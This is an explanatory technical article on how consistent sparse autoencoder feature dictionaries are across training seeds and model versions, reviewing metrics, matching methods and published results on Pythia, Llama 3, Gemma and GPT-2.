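# Whether sparse feature dictionaries stay useful across training seeds and model versions

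## What a feature dictionary is and how it can go out of date

A sparse feature dictionary is a list of directions in the internal activations of a neural network, usually a language model. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one concept that a person can name, such as percentages or adverbs of frequency. Researchers use dictionaries to read what a model represents at a given point in a text, and sometimes to change its behaviour by removing or strengthening one concept. They build a dictionary by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds the model's activations from a few entries, called features, in a large list.

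A dictionary describes one place in one model, so work that depends on it may not carry over to a new dictionary or model. Suppose a team trains a dictionary for its current model, has another language model write a short label for each of 100,000 features, and builds monitoring tools on those labels. If the team later retrains the dictionary, perhaps to make it larger, or the developer replaces the model, the team needs to know how much of the old work it can keep.

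Whether a dictionary stays useful depends partly on whether the model has one correct list of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe a common hope among researchers that SAEs could list every feature in a model, which might let them check, for example, that the model never lies. If such a list existed and SAEs found it, retraining the SAE would produce the same dictionary, and the team would lose nothing. In the largest model that Paulo and Belrose tried, only 30% of features reappeared when they changed the seed, which sets the SAE's random starting weights.

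### From activations to features

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of numbers and updates that vector layer by layer. The vector after a given layer is the token's activation there. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that many of these experiments use, it has 768 entries. Interpreting each entry, or neuron, on its own works poorly because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire in contexts that have little in common. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction spread over many neurons, and these directions overlap slightly. Only a few concepts apply to any one token, so the overlap does little harm, and a method that looks for sparse combinations of directions can in principle separate them.

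The basic SAE does this with two matrices. For an activation $x$, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give equations that come to the following, with $E$ and $D$ for the two matrices and $b$ and $c$ for learned constant vectors:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(E(x - c) + b)$$

$$\hat{x} = Dz + c$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The encoder $E$ has one row per feature, and multiplying it by the activation measures how strongly the activation points along each row. The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. The result, $z$, is the sparse code, which has one non-negative number per feature, most of them zero. The decoder $D$ has one column per feature, called its decoder vector, which is the direction the feature adds when it is active. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is therefore a weighted sum of a few decoder vectors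 plus a constant. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ adds the squared reconstruction error to an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the entries of $z$ multiplied by a chosen weight $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Many features make sense to people, but this is an empirical finding, since the loss has no term for it.

The L1 penalty increases with the size of each feature's activation as well as the number of active features, so it also shrinks every activation towards zero. Gao and colleagues avoid this with the TopK SAE, which drops the penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero. They scaled this design to 16 million features on GPT-4 activations, training on 40 billion tokens.

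The JumpReLU SAE (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *Jumping Ahead*) gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta$. An encoder value below $\theta$ becomes zero, and a value above it passes through unchanged. The number of active features can therefore differ from token to token, which a TopK SAE does not allow. The loss penalises the number of active features directly, but this count gives no training signal for $\theta$ because a tiny shift in the threshold usually leaves the count for any single token unchanged. The average loss over many tokens does change smoothly with $\theta$, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate its slope from the encoder values close to the threshold.

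Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs trained with different seeds have more features in common than TopK SAEs do, so the choice of SAE design affects how long a feature dictionary stays useful.

### Measuring how well a dictionary fits

The most common score is explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

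Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 means the dictionary does no better than always predicting the mean.

A high explained-variance score can hide a poor fit. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that many models produce a few enormous activation values at a few token positions. In the middle layers of the models studied, these outliers put between 70% and 99.9% of all variance along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs that direction well can score close to 1 even if it reconstructs the others poorly. The paper's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Normalising the activations before training reduces the problem a good deal in some published dictionaries. A team checking whether an old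 dictionary still fits an updated model should probably compute the score without the dominant direction, because otherwise a serious loss of fit could change the score only in the third decimal place.

The splice test measures the consequences for the model itself. The experimenter replaces the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, runs the remaining layers as usual, and records how far the next-token loss rises. (Next-token loss is the average penalty a model pays for giving low probability to the token that actually comes next.) Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, express the result as a fraction:

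$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the loss when the experimenter sets the activation to zero. Zeroing an activation in the model's main stream gives a very large $H_0$, so the fraction makes the SAE look better than it is. If the untouched loss is 2.0 and the zeroed loss is 12.0, a loss of 2.2 with the reconstruction in place counts as 98% recovered. Gao and colleagues report 98.2% for their 16-million-feature dictionary on this measure, but on the measure they prefer, GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place had the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The raw rise in loss is a safer measure. It also helps test whether a dictionary stays useful, because a team can splice an old dictionary into an updated model and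 measure the rise.

### Labels and their scores

People can't label millions of features by hand, so language models write the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, recorded where each feature fired over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they then showed 40 excerpts on which it was active, each 32 tokens long, to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and asked for a short description. They put the cost at $200 per million features.

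The detection score measures how well a label predicts where a feature fires. A language model reads the label and a set of fresh excerpts, then judges whether the feature fires anywhere in each excerpt. The score is the share of correct judgements. Paulo and Belrose scored labels for dictionaries of about 32,000 features, using 100 excerpts where the feature fired and 100 where it didn't. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

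A single score can hide how a label fails. Gao and colleagues describe a case from earlier work, which used a different scoring method. A feature fired only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but a label covering every use of "stop" still scored highly. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple trigger in the text. The feature's detection score was 0.6.

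The scores also change when the feature stays the same. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same features in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B while varying one part of the procedure at a time. They define reliability as the share of score variation that comes from lasting differences between features, and count anything under 0.5 as poor. Detection was the steadiest of the four scoring methods they tried, but its reliability in the two models was only 0.18 and 0.07 when they drew new example texts at random, and 0.15 and 0.41 when they changed the text corpus. Reliability was much higher (0.75 and 0.85) when they changed the model that wrote the labels. Averages over many features were also more stable, with the mean detection score on Pythia-160M staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. So a team can use detection scores to compare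 whole libraries before and after a model update, but a drop in one feature's score may only reflect a different draw of excerpts.

### Comparing two dictionaries

The features of an SAE come in no particular order, so feature 512 of one dictionary does not correspond to feature 512 of another. Researchers match features by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The usual cut-off for calling two features the same is 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. Chance does not produce a 0.7 in 768 dimensions, where the cosine of two random directions is typically around 0.04.

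There are two common ways to pick the pairs. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature of dictionary A with the most similar feature in dictionary B, so several features of A may share a partner. One-to-one matching gives every feature of A its own partner in B and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently.

A toy case with three features in three dimensions shows how the two can disagree. Let dictionary A contain weekday names (0.8, 0.6, 0), month names (0.8, −0.6, 0) and percent signs (0, 0, 1). Let dictionary B contain calendar words (1, 0, 0), work schedules (0, 1, 0) and percent signs (0, 0, 1). The cosines are:

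| | B: calendar words | B: work schedules | B: percent signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: weekday names | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A: month names | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 |
| A: percent signs | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nearest-neighbour matching from A to B pairs both weekday names and month names with calendar words at 0.8, and percent signs with percent signs, so all three features of A count as shared. One-to-one matching can use calendar words only once. The matching with the highest total similarity, 2.4, keeps the percent-sign pair, matches month names with calendar words, and leaves weekday names with work schedules at 0.6. That is below the cut-off, so only two of the three features count as shared. Nearest-neighbour matching from B to A also gives two of three, since work schedules have no match above 0.6. This disagreement arises naturally from feature splitting, in which several more specific features in a larger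 dictionary replace one feature of a small dictionary.

In real dictionaries the two rules mostly agree. Paulo and Belrose found that features fall into two groups, those with a close counterpart and those with nothing near them, and that the Hungarian algorithm pairs the vast majority of features with their nearest neighbour. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) applied both rules to their dictionaries and got nearly identical sets of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means identical. In a GPT-2 replication by Delisle and Tan, the choice of rule changed the measured sharing among the 50 most important features by less than 0.3 percentage points.

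Papers differ more in how they define a shared feature than in how they match features. Paulo and Belrose match encoder rows and decoder vectors separately and count a feature as shared only if both matchings pick the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. Other papers compare only the decoder vectors. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average best cosine, the fraction of features whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and the stricter count that requires the encoder and decoder to agree. Percentages from different papers can be compared only if they use the same definition.

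A more serious limitation is that a decoder vector gives the direction a feature adds but not when the feature fires. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts two training runs as agreeing only if both their dictionaries and their sparse codes approximately match, apart from the order and sign of the features. Codes often vary between runs even where the directions look fairly stable. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested the practical effect on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature, separately removed its one-to-one match from another seed's SAE, and compared the effects on the model's output. The second removal reproduced the first within Li's tolerance for between 12% and 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size.

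Li's algebra shows why 0.7 is a weak guarantee. At the layer itself, the relative error from using the match in place of the original is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the similarity of the two firing patterns, and $r$ is the ratio of their activation strengths. Even at the most favourable strength, $r = c\rho$, the error is $1 - (c\rho)^2$. Li's tolerance is 0.25, which requires $c\rho$ of at least 0.87, so a pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 fails at the layer even if the two features fire in perfect step. The cut-offs that best predicted success in his trial setting were 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder. He worked with image models and trained his SAEs on only 4,000 images, so the percentages may not carry over to language models, though the algebra does. A match at 0.7 is reasonable grounds for trying an old label on a new feature. It is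 poor grounds for assuming that an intervention built on the old feature will work the same way.

### What can change, and what a library contains

Experiments on whether dictionaries last have tested three different changes, and they put different demands on the old work.

When a team retrains a dictionary on the same model with a new seed, only the dictionary changes, and the old one still works as well as it did. Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, kept even the training data and its order fixed, so any difference came from the starting weights. Such experiments provide a baseline for comparing model versions. If a team trains separate dictionaries for an old and a new model and half the features differ, some of that difference would have appeared even if the model had not changed.

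Further training of the same model, for instance to make it follow instructions, starts from the old weights and usually keeps the layout of the activations roughly the same. The team can run the old dictionary unchanged on the updated model and use explained variance and the splice test to measure how much worse the dictionary fits. Researchers also train crosscoders, single dictionaries that cover both versions, to look for features that the further training added.

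A separately trained model is the hardest case. Its activation space may have a different number of dimensions, and even if the number is the same, its axes don't correspond to those of the old model. The cosine between decoder vectors from the two models is therefore meaningless without a map between the two spaces.

The four parts of a library depend on the old model to very different degrees. The directions (the encoder and decoder weights) depend on it most, for the reasons above. The labels are plain text and can be reused for any feature that fires on the same inputs. They are also cheap to write again at the price Paulo and colleagues give, so the expensive part of a labelled library is more likely to be the checking people have done on particular features and the tools that rely on them.

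The training recipe is the set of choices about design, sparsity, learning rate and data. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that their default settings carry over quite reliably to other models and layers once the activations have a standard scale. Their published experiments cover only Gemma 2 9B, and the claim rests on preliminary runs on the Pythia models. Some settings must change with dictionary or model size. Gao and colleagues found that the largest workable learning rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of features, and that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

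The test sets depend least on the old model because they consist of texts and questions. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 classification datasets to check whether a dictionary contains a feature for a known concept, such as sentiment or the language of a text. Karvonen and colleagues ran the eight measures in the *SAEBench* suite on more than 200 SAEs. One measure tests whether editing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the language spoken there. Such a test works only if the new model knows the facts, as a frontier model should. Simpler methods beat the SAEs on several of the suite's tasks, so some of this material would still be useful to a team that stopped using dictionaries.

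## Pythia 160M and Llama 3 8B: how many features recur under a second seed

The 30% figure comes from a dictionary for Llama 3 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. Paulo and Belrose did most of their experiments on Pythia 160M, a much smaller open model built for research. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the model's sixth feedforward block (the part of a layer that processes each token on its own). The SAEs differed only in their random starting weights. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, taken from the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia.

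The average cosine was 0.72 for features that the encoder and decoder matchings paired with the same partner, and 0.33 for features they paired with different partners. According to an earlier write-up by EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, the 0.7 cut-off was chosen because it excludes over 99% of the features on which the two matchings disagree. With that cut-off on both encoder and decoder, 42% of features are shared.

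The write-up describes the same model, layer, dictionary size and amount of training, but gives the share as 53%. Neither text explains the gap, so the figure may be uncertain by about ten points. At 42%, a team that had labelled all 32,768 features could reuse about 13,800 of those labels in the retrained dictionary. The other 19,000 or so features would need to be relabelled, or at least checked again.

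Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE's loss function, which has many separate low points. Which one training reaches depends on the starting weights. They add that one might still have expected these low points to share more features.

### Nine seeds instead of two

Comparing two dictionaries isn't enough to distinguish a feature that almost never recurs from one that happened to be missing once. Paulo and Belrose therefore trained seven more SAEs on the same data, for a total of nine, and matched all 36 pairs. On average, about 35% of the features in one dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

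That remainder is larger than it would be if every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new dictionary. In that case, only about 1% ($0.58^8$) would still be missing after eight more seeds. So features must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur, with some appearing nearly every time and others hardly ever. Training even two or three extra dictionaries would begin to show a team which labels are worth keeping. In EleutherAI's write-up, a third seed cut the unshared part of the first dictionary from 47% to 35%.

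The unmatched remainder shrinks slowly as the number of seeds grows. Paulo and Belrose found that a power law fits the curve significantly better with a constant term than without one, which would mean that some features have no counterpart however many seeds a team trains. Nine seeds are too few to settle this, and a later experiment on GPT-2 used 96.

Firing frequency only partly predicts whether a feature recurs. Over 10 million tokens, the features that fired most often appeared in all eight other dictionaries, and the rarest appeared in none. But many features found in no other dictionary fired more often than some found in all of them, so frequency alone would be a poor guide to which labels to trust.

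### Dictionary size, sparsity, training time and SAE type

Paulo and Belrose then varied the training settings on Pythia 160M. The share of features in common across seeds fell with larger dictionaries and with a larger $k$, which lets more features fire on each token. It rose with longer training. The share was nearly constant across the model's middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one.

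EleutherAI's write-up suggested feature absorption as a cause of the differences between seeds. In absorption, a specific feature fires in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for words starting with L may not fire on "lion" because a separate lion feature fires instead. If absorption affects different words in different seeds, their features will differ. However, absorption gets worse with longer training, whereas agreement between seeds improved, so Paulo and Belrose concluded that absorption is probably not the main cause. They also found no absorption in their Pythia SAEs, although the available test was designed for a different part of the model and may have missed it.

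In runs on GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs both did better than TopK SAEs. Like ReLU SAEs, Gated SAEs train with an L1 penalty, but they compute separately whether a feature fires and how strongly. Paulo and Belrose report that the advantage of ReLU SAEs remained after they controlled for sparsity, and later work on GPT-2 extends this comparison.

The Llama 3 8B dictionary had 131,000 features, and 30% of them were shared between seeds. The ICLR 2026 version of Paulo and Belrose's paper gives the same figure. They say the dictionary has the same ratio of features to activation dimensions as their smaller ones, so both the model and the dictionary grew, and the comparison can't show which of the two lowered the share. Dictionary size probably accounts for some of the drop, given the trend on Pythia. In its write-up, EleutherAI also tried 131,000 features on Pythia, with a looser test that ignored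 the cosine and required only that the encoder and decoder matchings pick the same partner. More than 30% of features still failed.

This trend is a concern for frontier models, whose dictionaries are likely to be much larger. EleutherAI stopped at 131,000 features because the Hungarian algorithm took eight hours and over 300 GB of memory, and its running time grows with the cube of the dictionary size. The same program would need well over a thousand years for a dictionary of 16 million features, the size Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4. Nearest-neighbour matching takes far less compute and gives nearly the same results, so a team could still measure how much of a very large dictionary recurs.

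### Unshared features often have good labels

To check whether unshared features were mostly noise, Paulo and Belrose compared the detection scores of the labels in two Pythia dictionaries. Features that recurred in more dictionaries had higher scores on average, and most pairs with low cosine similarity had low or middling scores. But a significant fraction of the features found in only one dictionary scored well.

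Some of their examples, with the labels shortened:

| Cosine of the pair | Feature in the first dictionary (score) | Its match in the second (score) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations (0.87) | Fragments inside longer words, often not English (0.56) |
| 0.27 | "The" and other common words in legal text (0.91) | Punctuation and short linking words (0.46) |
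| 0.44 | Abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations (0.85) | Punctuation marks (0.49) |
| 0.75 | Percent signs after numbers (0.95) | Percent signs after numbers (0.97) |
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" (0.94) | Adverbs of frequency (0.99) |

The three low-cosine pairs were chosen for contrast, by taking the highest available score in the first dictionary and the lowest in the second. The table therefore shows that such features exist but not that they are common.

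If a team built a tool on the Supreme Court feature and then retrained the SAE with a new seed, the new dictionary would contain nothing close to that feature, even though the language model had not changed and still represented whatever the old feature detected. So the absence of a concept from a dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way, but that researchers should not treat its features as a complete or universal list. This is a serious limitation for a safety check that depends on having found every relevant feature.

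### Earlier reports of closer agreement

Paulo and Belrose cite two 2024 papers for the finding that over 90% of features recur between seeds on GPT-2. They suggest that those papers got higher numbers because they used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs. The 90% figure is Paulo and Belrose's summary. In one of the papers, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) plotted each feature's best cosine with the other dictionary and described the features as similar.

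Dictionary size probably doesn't explain the closer agreement. The SAEs of Braun and colleagues began with 46,080 features, more than the 32,768 in the Pythia experiment, though only about 26,000 still fired by the end of training in the main dictionary they studied. Changing the seed also changed their sample of training text, so their two runs differed in more ways than those of Paulo and Belrose. The ReLU design is a more likely reason for the closer agreement.

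Braun and colleagues also found that agreement across seeds depends on the SAE's training loss. They trained some SAEs end to end, with a loss that measured how much the model's predictions changed when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activation, and that ignored reconstruction error. These SAEs learned quite different features under different seeds. Braun and colleagues suggest that many sets of features can lead to the same predictions through different computations in the later layers. When they added a penalty for changing the activations in those layers, the features became similar across seeds again.

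Some other evidence of agreement comes from dictionaries that shared a seed. In 2024, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov used the Hungarian algorithm to match features between dictionaries for neighbouring layers, with positive results. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind published for its Gemma 2 models. DeepMind's interpretability team then told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every SAE in the collection from the same seed. Features with the same index in two dictionaries of the same size would therefore begin in the same direction, and some of their later similarity may be left over from that start. Paulo and Belrose think the positive results probably depend on this choice of seed.

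Any study that matches one Gemma Scope dictionary with another, whether to compare layers or versions of a model, may likewise overstate how much of a library would carry over if a team trained the next dictionary from a new seed.

### The reply: an average cosine of 0.80

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, dispute the pessimistic reading. They argue that runs can agree closely with the right design and settings, and that researchers should measure this agreement routinely. One reason they give is that if features recur reliably, a team can match them across runs and reuse or refine the old labels. In the version published in 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, they propose reporting consistency as a standard measure alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

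Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ with $d$ features each, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, A') = \frac{1}{d}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{|\langle a_i,\, a'_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\|a_i\|\,\|a'_{\pi(i)}\|}$$

Here $a_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$, and $\pi$ is a one-to-one pairing of the features in the two dictionaries. PW-MCC is the average absolute cosine similarity between paired decoder vectors, under the pairing that maximizes it. A score of 1 means the dictionaries are identical apart from the order, scale and sign of their features.

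Song and colleagues also used Pythia 160M, but with a different set-up. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on the residual stream (the main activations passed from layer to layer) after layer 8, using 500 million tokens and three seeds. They compared seven SAE designs, trying a range of sparsity settings for each and keeping the setting with the highest PW-MCC. TopK scored highest, at 0.82 (rounded to 0.80 in their summary), and the standard ReLU design scored lowest, at 0.47. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 features and two seeds, TopK scored 0.79 and the standard design 0.57.

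Agreement rose steadily with how often a feature fires. For the TopK dictionaries on Pythia, the averages were:

| Firings per million tokens | Features | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

Values vary widely within each group, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 in the two rarest groups, so these averages are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that some frequent features do not recur.

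Song and colleagues also tested whether features with a high cosine similarity get similar labels. GPT-4.1 labelled each feature from the ten excerpts that activated it most strongly, then rated the similarity of each pair's labels from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. The groups with lower cosines averaged between 1.7 and 3.3. Each average covers only 20 pairs, and a label based on the strongest activations can miss what a feature does when it fires weakly.

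Some feature pairs with a low cosine still had similar labels. In one pair with a cosine between 0.34 and 0.58, both features fired on the word "yellow", and GPT-4.1 rated the similarity of their labels 9 out of 10. A team that compared labels as well as directions could recover some features that a cosine cut-off would discard.

### How 42% and 0.80 can both be true

Paulo and Belrose count the pairs that pass a threshold, while Song and colleagues average the cosines of all pairs. An average of 0.80 can correspond to very different counts. If half the pairs have a cosine of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, the average is 0.80, but only 50% of the features pass the 0.7 cut-off. If 80% of the pairs have a cosine of 0.95 and the rest 0.20, the average is also 0.80, but 80% pass. A team that knows only the PW-MCC cannot distinguish the two cases, although it would have 60% more labels to keep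 in the second.

The published data limit what share of pairs in Song and colleagues' own dictionaries could have passed 0.7. In their comparison of labels, 13,640 of the 16,383 pairs (83%) had a cosine above 0.58, so at most 83% can have passed 0.7. If those two runs averaged 0.82, as the three runs together did, at least 53% of the pairs must have had a decoder cosine above 0.7 to produce that average. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder rows to match, which would lower the share by an unknown amount.

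Even the lower limit is above 42%, so the definitions probably don't explain the whole difference. The average cosines support this. In Paulo and Belrose's comparison, the pairs with consistent partners averaged 0.72 and the others 0.33, so the overall average must be below 0.72. Song and colleagues' dictionaries seem to agree better, and at least two of their choices would favour this. Their dictionaries were half the size, and they picked the sparsity setting that gave the best agreement. But they trained on a sixteenth as many tokens, which should have lowered agreement, based on the trend Paulo and Belrose found.

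Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. Dead features, which never or almost never fire, may explain part of this difference. A dead feature gets little or no training signal, so its direction stays close to its random starting point and lowers the average stability. Song and colleagues found more dead features in the standard ReLU dictionaries than in the TopK ones. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* addresses this by counting a feature only if the cosine between its encoder row and decoder vector is above 0.1. A team comparing designs should apply such a filter first. It should also compare them at the same sparsity, as the later GPT-2 experiments did.

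Neither the count nor the average shows whether matched features do the same thing in the model. Li suggests that such studies should report both how many pairs have a high cosine similarity and how many have similar effects on the model's output.

### When sparse data allow only one dictionary

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement, building on Hillar and Sommer's (2015) work on when sparse data determine a dictionary uniquely.

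For example, if every data point in a plane is a multiple of exactly one of three different directions, the points lie on three lines through the origin. Any dictionary of three directions that rebuilds each point from a single feature must use those lines, so the data determine the dictionary. If each point instead mixes two of the directions, the points fill the plane. Any two directions that aren't parallel can rebuild every point in the plane, so infinitely many dictionaries fit equally well.

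The general version uses the spark condition. A dictionary $A$ satisfies it at sparsity $k$ if, for any two codes $f$ and $f'$ with at most $k$ active features each,

$$Af = Af' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f'$$

Different sparse codes always give different reconstructions exactly when every set of $2k$ decoder vectors is linearly independent, meaning that no vector in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If some $2k$ vectors were dependent, a weighted sum of them, with weights that aren't all zero, would equal zero. Moving half of the terms to the other side would give two different codes with the same reconstruction.

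A space with $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ independent vectors, so the condition can hold only if $2k \le m$. The plane allows $k = 1$ but not $k = 2$, which matches the two cases above.

The theorem fixes $k$ and concerns data built from a particular finite set of sparse codes. If two dictionaries both satisfy the spark condition, and both rebuild these data exactly with at most $k$ features per point, then they are the same dictionary apart from the order and scale of their features. A set of

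$$n = k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

codes is large enough for this, where $d$ is the number of features.

Song and colleagues argue that TopK SAEs suit this theorem well because they allow only $k$ active features and training pushes their reconstruction error towards zero. They also prove that the spark condition holds if the encoder always recovers each code from that code's reconstruction. If two different codes had the same reconstruction, the encoder would have to return both for a single input, which is impossible. The encoder recovers every code if the reconstruction error is exactly zero and every possible code with at most $k$ active features occurs in the training data.

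Real activations are unlikely to meet these requirements. Trained SAEs always leave some error, even with 16 million features. Most combinations of features also never occur in text. For example, a token in Go code will rarely activate a feature for Supreme Court citations. Song and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify full coverage on finite data, and suggest approximating it with diverse training text. With their real settings, 16,384 features and $k = 20$, the formula gives about $10^{133}$ codes, compared with 500 million training tokens.

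That count is sufficient, but far fewer examples may be enough in practice. In one synthetic test with 16 features and $k = 3$, the formula gives 940,800 codes, but Song and colleagues got nearly perfect recovery from 50,000 data points. A more basic limitation is that the theorem compares dictionaries that already fit perfectly and does not guarantee that training will find one. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the many low points of the loss. The theorem also assumes a fixed $k$, but real tokens may not all have the same number of active concepts. Song and colleagues list guarantees under realistic assumptions as an open question.

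### Synthetic data with too many or too few features

On artificial data, a researcher knows the right answer and can check whether agreement between runs means that the runs found it. Song and colleagues drew a random dictionary of true features and made each data point by adding together a few of them at random strengths. They then trained SAEs with different seeds on the result and measured two things: how well each dictionary matched the truth, and how well the dictionaries matched each other. For TopK SAEs, they found:

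| True features | Features in the SAE | Match to the truth | Match between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | Similar |
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

When an SAE had exactly as many features as the true dictionary, TopK nearly recovered that dictionary, while the standard ReLU SAE reached only 0.63.

An SAE with twice as many features as it needed still found the true ones, but its runs agreed less with each other. Song and colleagues explain that a large dictionary can hold several good versions of the same true feature, and different runs keep different versions. The scores also differ because the match to the truth counts only the 80 SAE features paired with a true feature, while the match between runs averages over all 160. If the best 80 pairs agreed at 0.95, the other 80 would average only 0.59. In that case, only the useful half of a feature library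 would carry over to another run.

With too few features, both scores fell because the SAE could not represent most of the true features. The real drop is probably larger than the scores show. In an appendix, Song and colleagues report almost the same scores (0.74 and 0.62) for SAEs of the same size on data with only 20 dimensions. In 20 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 800 other random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.67, so a score of 0.75 is only a little better than chance. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia 160M, the best of 16,384 random directions reaches only about 0.15, so a cosine of 0.6 there is strong evidence of a real match.

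Language models probably represent far more concepts than any dictionary has room for, and some concepts occur much more often than others. To imitate this, Song and colleagues sorted 800 true features into ten groups, made some groups much more common than others, and trained SAEs with 80 features. Common groups got more than their proportional share of the SAE features. In one version, the most common group occurred ten times as often as the rarest, and the fitted curve predicts about 22 times as many features for it. That is roughly 36 of the 80 features for the most common group and one or two for the rarest.

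A single dictionary can therefore have enough room for common concepts but far too little for rare ones, which fits the rising cosines in the Pythia data. This is a problem for safety work if the concepts that matter most, such as signs of deception, are rare in ordinary text, because labels for those features would be among the least likely to still apply after retraining.

Song and colleagues also varied $k$ on synthetic data in which exactly eight features were active at a time. The learned dictionary matched the ground truth best at $k = 8$, and too small a $k$ hurt the match more than too large a one. The spark condition can't explain this peak, because it would need at least 16 dimensions and the data had only eight. They recommend trying several values of $k$ on real activations and looking for the one with high agreement between runs. They warn that high agreement with poor reconstruction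 can mean that $k$ is too small and the dictionary is consistent but incomplete.

The warning may apply to their best result on Pythia. The score of 0.82 came at $k = 20$, the smallest value they tried, so their search did not show where agreement peaks. On Gemma 2 2B, the best $k$ was 80, well inside the range they tried. A team that copies this method should check the reconstruction error at the chosen $k$ before taking a high PW-MCC as a sign that its labels will last.

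## GPT-2 with 96 seeds: which features recur and which do not

Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries, which is too few to estimate how often any one feature recurs. A feature that appears in 5% of training runs has a one-in-three chance of appearing at least once in eight others. To measure recurrence feature by feature, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small. Each has 16,384 features, allows 64 to be active per token, and reconstructs the residual stream after layer 7. They trained all 96 on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order.

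### The reappearance probability

Gerasimov and colleagues take one dictionary as the anchor and look for each of its features in the other 95. The fraction of dictionaries that contain a counterpart is the feature's reappearance probability:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos\left(d_i,\, d_j^{(s)}\right) \ge 0.7\right]$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ in the anchor, and $d_j^{(s)}$ is the decoder vector of feature $j$ in dictionary $s$. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They call a feature stable if its probability is at least 0.95 (a counterpart in at least 91 of the 95 dictionaries) and unstable if its probability is at most 0.05 (a counterpart in at most four).

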